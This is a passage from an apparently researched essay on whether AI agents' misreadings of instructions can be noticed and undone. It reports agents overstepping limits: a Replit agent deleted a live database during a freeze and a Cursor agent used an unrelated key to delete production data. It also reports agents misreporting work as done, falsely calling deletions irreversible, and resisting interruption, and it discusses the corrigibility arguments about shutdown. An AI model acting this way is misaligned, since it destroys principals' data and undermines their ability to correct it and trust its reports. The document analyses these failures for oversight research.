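Critical failures, which are round trips that lower the score by at least ten points, caused about 80% of all the damage. A typical run went almost perfectly for several rounds, then lost 10 to 30 points or more at once. Most of the harm here came from a few large errors, whereas the defense assumes that each error is small.

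The errors were also hard to see. Weaker models mostly deleted content, but the leading ones mostly changed it, so the document still looked complete. Early results could also mislead a principal. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% of the content after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT-5 preserved only 48% and Kimi K2.5 preserved 64%.

These results also conflict with the assumption of a constant, independent risk. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a 13.7% chance of a critical failure in every round trip, 77% of its runs would have had at least one by the end, but only 49.7% did. One explanation is that some documents are much harder than others, as in Zhao's argument. Another is that later rounds often repeated edits the model had already done.

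DELEGATE-52 shows how damage persists. Each edit happens in a new session, so the model sees only the current document and can't know that 800 grams of butter used to be 200. But the instructions are explicit, so the original errors are failures of execution rather than misreadings. The test also doesn't show a model drawing new conclusions from a damaged figure, as the agent did from its count of lost customers.

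Four models scored about six points worse on average when given tools for reading files, writing files and running code, although Laban and colleagues used only a basic setup and a better one might help. They also extended the test to 100 edits, and the best of four GPT models fell below 60% with no sign of leveling off.

### False assumptions and outdated plans

Wang and colleagues studied why agents fail at longer tasks by building tasks of increasing length for websites, an operating system, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. For the websites and the operating system, they started with tasks that GPT-5-mini always completed and added steps, so that any new failures would come from the extra length. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 1,995 of 3,132 runs. In the robot tasks, the GPT-5 agents' success fell from 93% at the shortest length to 7% at the longest.

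An AI judge then sorted the failures into seven types. Planning errors were the largest group in every setting, from 37% of failures in the operating system to 95% with the robot arms. False assumptions caused 7.5% of the database failures. In the web tasks they caused 5.4% of Claude's failures and 1.4% of GPT-5-mini's. The type closest to inherited error, in which early mistakes distort later work, accounted for 0.1% of failures in the operating system and none elsewhere.

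Taken at face value, this is good evidence against the worry in this section. But in their worked examples, Wang and colleagues label each failure by its nearest cause, so a bad plan that follows from an earlier misreading would probably count as a planning error. Their tasks also have definite answers, so an agent has less room to keep building on a wrong interpretation without failing. In the operating system, 26% of failures came from misunderstanding the instruction, and the study doesn't show how much later work depended on those misunderstandings.

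The labels are moderately reliable. Two experts who labeled the same 40 failures had an agreement score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The agreement score between the AI judge and a human was 0.84.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) comes closer to ordinary office work. Its 108 computer tasks, such as claiming expenses or processing purchase orders, take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Some tasks change while the agent is working, and some leave out information that the agent has to find or ask for. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit.

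Agents completed a much smaller share of longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Agents still earned substantial partial credit on long tasks, so a principal could receive a result that is mostly right but unusable. Agents also scored poorly on 44% of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour, often because those tasks needed quick reactions or careful looking.

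The purchase-order task is the clearest example of agents sticking to an early decision despite later information. While the agent is working, a message overrides one of its starting rules, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents tended to carry on with their existing plan. The XLANG researchers found that once an early decision had become part of the plan, agents often didn't go back and repair everything that depended on it in response to later evidence. In other tasks, agents forgot a required file format or lost details they had collected hundreds of steps earlier.

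This evidence comes from reading individual runs, so it shows that inherited errors happen but not how often. It also concerns plans that were right when the agent made them. That is in some ways an easier case than a misreading, because the agent received an explicit message that its premise had changed, whereas the bookkeeping agent did not.

### Whether stronger agents repair more of their own errors

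Supporters of the defense can reply that an agent doesn't have to avoid every error if it can find and fix its own, and that stronger models do this better. The growth in time horizons supports them to some extent. If a task took 1,000 actions and any mistake caused failure, an agent would need to get each action right 99.93% of the time to succeed in half its attempts. More plausibly, agents make mistakes fairly often and recover from many of them. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent can hardly finish such a task without discovering that some of its earlier ideas were wrong.

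DELEGATE-52 also found rapid improvement. GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content after 20 edits, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%. But Laban and colleagues say stronger models do better because their critical failures come later and less often. This is evidence that stronger models cause less damage, but it doesn't show that they repair more of it.

The direct evidence on repair is less encouraging. In OSWorld 2.0, every model the researchers analyzed spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them, even though the agents failed most of their tasks. Sometimes they noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, highlights earlier research in which models did not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless they had outside evidence to check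 it against.

Whether the reply works depends mainly on that outside evidence. When an agent writes faulty code, a test fails or the program crashes, and a stronger agent can make better use of this evidence. When an agent misreads what its principal wanted, there may be no such evidence, or the evidence may support the misreading, as the prediction test and the experiment did for the bookkeeping agent. METR's November results show a similar difference between work that a program can check and work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

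A stronger agent might still think to check its list of lost customers against the billing records. The defense depends on this kind of recovery, and better general knowledge should make it more likely. None of these studies measures it, because they test whether an agent reaches a known result rather than whether it questions its own reading of the request.

An agent's skill at overcoming obstacles can also make an inherited error worse. A weaker agent might have failed to train the prediction model and asked the manager for help, which could have led her to notice the faulty definition. An agent that solves every technical problem by itself goes on to send the offers without asking her for help.

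## Which mistakes can be undone?

The defense requires that a principal who finds a misreading can easily reverse it. The manager of the bookkeeping company can throw away a faulty prediction model, but she can't unsend offers that thousands of customers have already read. Reversibility also depends on the circumstances of the action. If an agent overwrites a file, the mistake may be trivial to repair when a good copy exists and nobody has used the new version, and very hard otherwise.

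### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The principal can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

A record alone is not enough to undo a mistake. A log might show that the assistant removed a colleague's access to the shared folder, but if only the IT department can grant access, the manager has to wait for someone there to restore it.

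Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to sort agents' actions into five classes. They also classified 536 tools from 20 programs that connect agents to services such as GitHub and Stripe. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Tools in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Reading a file | 333 (62.1%) |
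| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state, with all three conditions met | Editing a private file after saving a copy | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited and predictable cost, to a state the principal accepts as equivalent | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing someone's access to a system | 39 (7.3%) |
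| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending a confidential file to a stranger | 115 (21.5%) |

An action belongs to the class of its worst effect, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. The classes assume that the tool does exactly what the agent requests. This assumption fits cases where the agent misreads an instruction, because the tool usually works correctly and the error is in the request.

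The registry classes 57% of the 203 tools that change anything as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi warn that these classifications are draft judgments made with AI assistance and don't measure how often agents do irreversible things. Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Only 75 of the review's ratings matched the registry's, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The review covered all 31 tools that the registry lists as restorable, but it put only two tools in that class. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who would have to reverse it.

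A tool's name often doesn't show whether its effects can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether an unsaved draft survives closing and reopening a browser tab. Text in a simple box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three.

### When restoring old work erases new work

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in a document, a colleague then edits the same document, and the principal notices the mistake only afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first puts back a saved copy of the whole file. The second is more cautious and puts the copy back only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third compares the versions and tries to remove only the agent's change. For each method, the result was the same on all four versions of the test file.

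| Method | No later edit | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put back the saved copy | File restored | Colleague's work lost | Colleague's work lost |
| Put it back only if the file is unchanged | File restored | Colleague's work kept, mistake left for a person to fix | Colleague's work kept, mistake left for a person to fix |
| Remove only the agent's change | File restored | Colleague's work kept, mistake removed | Colleague's work kept, mistake left for a person to fix |

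The same thing happened in a database. An agent's tool created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table erased the row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that checked only for that match would have passed despite the lost row.

In Git, the standard system for tracking versions of software, the obvious undo command could remove the wrong person's work because it takes back the most recent saved change. When a contributor had saved a change after the agent, the command removed the contributor's change from the project's history and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file stayed on the disk.

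Waghmare and Sufi used small made-up files and picked cases likely to expose problems, so their results don't show how often these problems occur in practice. The results do show why mistakes get harder to reverse over time. Restoring a saved copy is usually enough soon after a mistake, but later someone has to work out which changes to keep.

For example, suppose the manager's assistant wrongly merged 500 pairs of spreadsheets, and each merged file has a 5% chance of being edited by a colleague on any working day. If the manager finds the mistake after one working day, about 25 files contain later edits. After five working days, about 113 do, and after 20, about 321. The assistant can restore the untouched files automatically, but in the others it has to separate good changes from bad, and a person has to decide where the two overlap. The square-root rule for check-ins included only the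 agent's own later decisions as rework, so if colleagues are also building on the mistake, the principal should check more often than under that rule.

A delay in noticing a mistake can also make it impossible to undo. The hosting company Railway lets customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, as Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A principal who checks an agent's work once a week would often discover a mistaken deletion after the 48 hours had passed.

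### Undoing an action and undoing its consequences

Restoration brings back the earlier state exactly, while compensation offsets a harm but leaves some difference from that state. For many actions, "undo" restores what is on the screen but does not reverse effects elsewhere.

If an agent posts a message and then deletes it, the people who read it still know what it said. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class any deliberate message to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete it. A leaked file is an even clearer case, since a stranger who downloaded it still has it after the principal withdraws the link. A backup doesn't help because the principal never lost the file.

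A payment is often easier to reverse. If the agent books the researcher in Lyon a room for the wrong nights, it can cancel, and the hotel refunds her money minus a known fee. But if every hotel near the venue fills up before the agent notices, the refund does not get her a room. Waghmare and Sufi make the general point that an available refund doesn't show that all the consequences are limited.

The difference left behind can also be harmless. In one of the database tests, creating and then deleting a table left an empty internal table that hardly any user would notice. Because that internal table remained, the deletion was strictly compensation, but the principal would have no reason to care.

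The distinction between restoration and compensation matters for a defense meant to work without settling what people value. A principal can restore a file exactly without judging how much it was worth, but compensation requires a judgment that the new situation is about as good as the old one. If the researcher has never decided how much a short walk is worth to her, she may not know whether a 60-euro refund makes up for a hotel farther away. The defense is therefore strongest where exact restoration is possible, because compensation brings some of the incoherence that the defense was meant to tolerate into the correction.

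### Rollback in agents that remember

If an agent keeps information between sessions, a wrong guess can stay in its memory and influence later jobs even after the principal has repaired the original job. To undo the mistake fully, the principal also has to correct the memory.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works relevant to such agents. Only 27 of them, about 6%, offer any way to roll back decisions that relied on stored information, and none reports how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took. 269 deal with retrieving stored information. The survey is not exhaustive and its counts are estimates. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so they are more likely to have overcounted its share of the field than undercounted it.

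The 27 works also cover three quite different abilities. Suppose the manager's assistant saves a note that any file unopened for a year is clutter, then reorganizes half the folder and emails an archived spreadsheet to an outside auditor.

- Rolling back the agent's internal state means removing the note.
- Rolling back the workflow means reversing the half-finished reorganization.
- Rolling back external effects means dealing with the email.

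Ding and colleagues consider the last of these the most important and the rarest, because changing an agent's memory cannot repair an irreversible action it has taken in the outside world.

Even removing the note may not be simple. Agents often condense their memories into summaries, and Ding and colleagues point out that a deleted fact can survive in a summary written before the deletion. The manager could correct the assistant in March and find it using the same rule again in June. She would also have trouble identifying every action the note had influenced, unless the assistant had recorded which stored information it used for each action.

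### How often agents do something irreversible

The best available figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as editing a file) made by customers' agents. Claude classified each call, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

This share is much lower than the 21.5% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi classify as irreversible, but the two figures don't conflict, because the registry counts each tool once, no matter how often agents use it.

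A small share per call can become a large one over a long task. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in a run of n calls would be

1 − 0.992^n.

This gives about 16% for a run of 22 calls, 43% for 71 and 55% for 100.

The assumption is crude, because irreversible calls are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work. An agent that answers customers' emails makes them constantly, while one that edits code may make none. Suppose a tenth of the calls are irreversible in 8% of runs, and none are in the rest. Overall, 0.8% of calls are still irreversible, but only about 8% of 100-call runs would include one, instead of the 55% expected if every call were equally likely to be irreversible.

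Anthropic's data can't show which pattern is closer to the truth, because Anthropic looked at calls in isolation and could not reconstruct their sequences. It also could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

Most irreversible calls are presumably what the principal wanted. If one in a hundred of them rested on a misreading, and the same independence held, a run of 100 calls would have about a 0.8% chance of containing an irreversible mistake. That risk may be acceptable to a single principal, but across a million such runs, about 8,000 would contain such a mistake.

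### Why software is a favorable case

Supporters of the defense can point out that much of what agents do today is software engineering, where mistakes are easy to undo. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample. Programmers normally keep their code in a version-control system such as Git, so they can return to any version they have saved. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, undoing an ordinary saved change in Git restored everything they measured. Anthropic notes that people can also run code to see whether it works, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort.

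This is a good reason to expect many current mistakes to be easy to correct, but it may not last as agents take on other work. The sample also gives extra weight to coding, because jobs with many repeated file edits contribute more calls.

Even in software, version control usually protects the code but not everything the code affects. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a booking program in seconds, but this does not bring back bookings deleted from its live database. Two of the best-known accidents with coding agents destroyed this kind of data.

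### Agents that destroyed data

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without approval. It still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion, but he tried anyway and recovered the data.

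The deletion was closer to disobedience than to a misreading, because the instruction was clear, but it still shows how reversal can work. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating test databases from live ones and improving its rollback system. According to Replit's description, quoted in The Stack, a rollback resets the "entire development environment", including edits the user has made. Like the saved copy in Waghmare and Sufi's experiment, it can remove good work along with bad.

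PocketOS makes booking software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how, in April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login credential did not match. Nobody had told the agent what to do about this. It filled the gap by finding an access key in an unrelated file and deleting a storage volume at Railway, which took nine seconds. The volume held the company's live data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

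The only backup Crane could reach was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them, and he spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Restoring the old backup also left recent customers without accounts in the database, though the payment system was still billing them.

Railway recovered the data three days after the deletion, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters such as a fire at a data center. Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but the route the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the deletion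 was hard to recover rather than irreversible, because Crane needed other people to reverse it. Recovering the data did not make up for the weekend the rental businesses had lost.

In late 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He got the files back through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

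Recovery is not always so complete. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of a television competition weeks before broadcast. The backup had failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI, so it is unclear whether an agent caused the loss.

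Dramatic accidents are more likely to make the news, so news reports can't show how often agents destroy data. They do suggest that recovery depends on a copy surviving somewhere. Baude and Crane both got their data back because the agent had not deleted every copy.

These cases also suggest that agents can misjudge what is reversible. The PocketOS agent did not check what it was about to delete and afterwards called the deletion irreversible, but Railway recovered the data. The Replit agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. A principal who believed such a claim might give up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge one.

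## Do people notice misreadings, and do agents accept correction?

Even a perfect backup helps only if the principal notices the mistake and the agent will stop and change course when corrected. Most of the evidence on whether people notice mistakes comes from software development, where researchers can study records of people working with agents. There is much less evidence on whether agents accept correction, so the answer still rests largely on argument.

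### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy draws on two sources. One is the sample of tool calls by customers' agents that gave the share of irreversible actions. The other is Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, which provides complete sessions but is a single product that people use mainly for software.

In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then shortened somewhat. The increase was steady across model releases, which suggests that users were learning to trust the agent with more and that the agent was also improving.

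The table shows how supervision varied with the user's experience and the difficulty of the task.

| Measure | Newer users or simplest tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user lets every action through automatically | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |
| Tool calls with some human involvement (customers' agents) | 87% | 67% |

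On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).

Anthropic thinks experienced users have found a better way to supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This account fits results inside the company, where Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled from August to December while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

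The same figures could mean that experienced users see less. Users who auto-approve every action learn what the agent did only afterward, if at all. Approving each action by hand may not be much safer, since users approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. An interruption shows that the user noticed something, but not how many other mistakes they missed. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work, where more goes wrong.

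The study can't show which account is right. Claude sometimes detected human involvement in tool calls where there was none, so 87% and 67% are upper bounds. Claude Code's default settings require approval for each action, which pushes new users toward that style of supervision. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been unusual from the start. Experienced users might find it harder to step in at the right moment in other fields, where work is harder to check.

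### What newer records add

Long agentic tasks make up a growing part of Claude's use, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude made the other 30% or so of the planning decisions, where a wrong guess is likely to be a misreading rather than a technical slip.

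Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, with about five for novices at a task and twelve for experts. People could therefore interrupt a larger share of turns while interrupting less often per action. For example, a user who interrupts 5% of five-action turns steps in once per 100 actions, while one who interrupts 9% of twelve-action turns steps in once per 133. This comparison is rough, because knowing a subject well is different from having used Claude Code for a long time.

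Experts were better at rescuing troubled sessions. They achieved success that Anthropic could verify, such as passing tests, in 15% of these sessions, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. PersonaCUABench suggested that people who know little about a task also leave the most for an agent to guess, so those who most need to correct an agent may be the least able to. Anthropic's analysis excludes sessions that ran without a user taking part, which are a substantial share of the total.

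Developers differ in how closely they say they watch agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of those surveyed said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched in real time, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked. Waiting for the result was reasonable because they usually gave agents small tasks. It would be riskier with a week of work.

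Many developers prefer to check in at selected points. In the survey, 65% wanted the agent to pause before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% when instructions were ambiguous. Among 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. Their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, give the best picture of the mistakes that people do notice. They used an AI model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done, and kept 16,118. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of them. For example, a developer who asked for pagination wanted numbered pages but got a page that kept loading as the reader scrolled. In 38% of episodes the agent had broken an explicit rule, and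 in 23% it had misreported its own work, for example by saying that a task was finished when it was not. (An episode could fall into more than one group.)

In 90.5% of episodes, the mistake took up effort or damaged trust but did no irreversible harm to a system, which strongly favors the defense. However, Tang and colleagues could count a mistake only if the developer complained about it in the chat, so their data leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, which may include some of the most harmful. The ratings of harm are also uncertain, since the AI judge matched human experts on only 64% of a sample.

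When the records showed that a problem was resolved, the developer had explicitly asked for the correction 91.5% of the time. This suggests that agents rarely correct their mistakes without prompting, but the study's design exaggerates the effect because it didn't count mistakes that agents fixed before anyone objected.

### Finding the mistake in a long run

A principal can look at an agent's work and still miss what is wrong with it. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analyzed biological data. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run. They counted a decision as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from any route to solving the task.

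After its first mistake, the agent failed the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, it noticed in only about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues call these findings directional because the samples were smaller than those for their other results. The strict definition leaves out small slips that never threatened the task, so agents probably recover from ordinary errors more often than this. The figures also exclude about 43% of failed runs, in which trouble built up gradually with no single turning point.

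Recovery depended heavily on the feedback agents got from the environment. In software repair, agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test exposed the problem. In the terminal tasks, they usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. The high recovery rate in software repair may not carry over to misreadings, because tests may not catch them.

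In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own. Errors tend to come in short strings, which helps explain this. In the terminal tasks, 5.3% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 58.1% of those that followed a wrong one. If those chances stay the same throughout a run, a string of wrong steps lasts 1/(1 − 0.581), or about 2.4 steps on average. The agent then goes back to taking sensible steps, but they build on the results of the wrong ones. A principal who reads only the end of a failed run's record will therefore usually see nothing wrong.

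Sometimes an agent completed its task but caused serious damage that the result didn't show. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions across the runs. None were necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room, and still passed the task's final check.

They also tested whether another AI could find the mistake, using six strong models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The best of the six identified the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. The models were better at judging whether a run had failed, but still unreliable. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the failures.

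Scout, a much smaller model that Rahman and colleagues trained on the human labels, found mistakes more accurately than these judges. When Scout chose among several attempts at each terminal task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This is encouraging for mistakes that people can label consistently. The two annotators agreed fairly well on where the first mistake was (an agreement score of 0.73). But they read whole runs with a purpose-built tool, and the tasks had right answers, whereas a busy principal may see only the finished work and a summary.

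### Twice the output and no more reversals

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of using AI to double output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly.

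Someone has to notice a fault before a change is reversed, and the company's developers were checking less. The obvious explanation, that AI helped them do twice as much work of about the same quality, may therefore be wrong. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The number of changes per reviewer doubled. Software took over part of the checking, with automated review growing from about 19% of changes to 84%.

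The share of changes that a company reverses is roughly the share that are faulty multiplied by the chance that someone finds and reverses a faulty change. The table uses made-up numbers to show how two very different situations could produce the same share of reversed changes.

| Situation | Changes that are faulty | Faulty changes that someone reverses | All changes reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
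| Before AI | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| After, with equally good work and review | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| After, with worse work and thinner review | 4% | 25% | 1% |

Some of the other evidence suggests that the work was good. In the week or two after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. Human reviewers also left about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on others of similar size by the same author in the same month. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while new features grew 2.1 times, although some of those fixes may have dealt with old faults. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that their measures could have missed slower damage.

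Reversals are an especially poor measure of misreadings. The developer who wanted numbered pages would probably ask for another change rather than remove the scrolling page, so the record would show two successful changes and no reversal. An automated reviewer might approve both, because the code for the scrolling page could be good.

Review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organizations, including many prominent AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. The figure for other changes was 46%, though some of these probably involved AI use that left no trace. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most changes people made with AI's help were closed without any explicit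 review.

### When agents work in teams

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents working in a team can check less than an agent working alone, so an organization short of human reviewers may not be able to rely on its agents to check one another.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered only 14 treatments. A program that kept to the budget would miss at least half the cases, so the agents had to decide how far to exceed it.

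Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders who each wrote one part of a program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and about 5 points or less with two weaker models.

Teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they discovered it. Across the runs from all five models, single agents had a catch rate 24 points higher than teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues used a regression to compare runs that matched on testing, discovery and attempted repair, the difference shrank to about 4 points. Missing checks therefore seem to account for most of the gap, though runs with more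 checking may have differed in other ways.

A coder that kept to its own part was usually following instructions, and a principal who read each part separately might find nothing wrong. Having agents review one another's parts did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole program, with authority to change any part of it.

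The gaps were smaller in a second task, a program that recommended news articles, and missing checks explained less of them. All the agents were Claude models. The study uses the single agent's balance between lives and money as the standard, although a real hospital might have wanted a different balance.

### When the principal objects

In everyday use, a correction can fail because the agent doesn't keep to it. Tang and colleagues describe agents that kept breaking a rule despite repeated objections. One such rule was to mark tasks as done only after the developer had approved them. They attribute about 74% of rule violations to ordinary failures to follow instructions. Problems also tended to recur in later sessions on the same project. The overall rate of problems fell over time, but broken rules and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them.

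Interrupting an agent at least gives the user a chance to start again. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a user asked the agent to update a project's README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd is concerned about a more capable agent whose strongest aim is to carry out its last instruction. Such an agent has a reason to avoid correction, because a new instruction could prevent it from finishing the old one. Suppose the manager calls on Tuesday to say that a file can be unopened for a year and still be important. An assistant devoted to Monday's instruction could stop checking its messages until the folder was tidy, without having to fight her.

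As a fix, Herd proposes making every task secondary to accepting later instructions. "Tidy the folder" would become "above all, accept and follow what I tell you next, and meanwhile tidy the folder." But this agent would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it couldn't follow further instructions once shut down. He therefore suggests that the agent rank shutting down when told to first, staying open to new instructions second, and pursuing its latest task third. He says this feels "uncomfortably like a clumsy hack", but notes that current models are already fairly good at ranking several goals.

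He adds that the agent might also shut down if it thinks its principal would probably want it to, or if the principal is missing. This is hard to apply to long tasks because the principal is away for most of the work. A strict version of this rule would stop the manager's assistant on Monday evening, while a loose one would let it carry on all week with the wrong idea of what counts as clutter.

In artificial tests, some models interfered with attempts to stop them mid-task, while others complied. These tests show that the problem can arise, but they give little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary work.

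### Whether nearly corrigible is close enough

Christiano thinks an agent can avoid Herd's problem if it acts on what its principal wants at the moment. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, he points out that people's short-term preferences include being able to correct the agent. When the principal presses the off button, such an agent stops because the principal now prefers that and the agent has no separate attachment to the unfinished task.

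This preference is also unusually easy to predict. Christiano argues that an agent doesn't need a detailed understanding of people to know that they want it to stop when they press the button and don't want it to lie to them. This helps the defense because the assistant can predict that the manager wants it to listen when she calls, even though she has never decided what counts as clutter.

Christiano also claims that an approximately corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible. Even if the agent is partly wrong about what its principal wants, it can tell that the principal would like the error fixed, so it helps find and fix the error. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because a small misstep leads back to the path. The claim doesn't cover an agent that accepts correction only because doing so serves its own long-term goals. If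 those goals differ even slightly from the principal's, the agent may come to treat the principal as an opponent.

Christiano grants that an agent that learns to be corrigible could still fail in unfamiliar situations. In a long exchange with him, Wei Dai doubted that an agent could safely learn to be corrigible at all. Christiano hoped to train agents by breaking requests into small pieces. Dai replied that people rely on knowledge they can't put into words when they judge what someone means or what would keep that person in control, and that they need to see the whole request to use that knowledge. An agent that learned from small pieces might take instructions too literally without realizing it. An agent that learned from people working on larger pieces might corrupt their judgment and then learn from that corrupted judgment.

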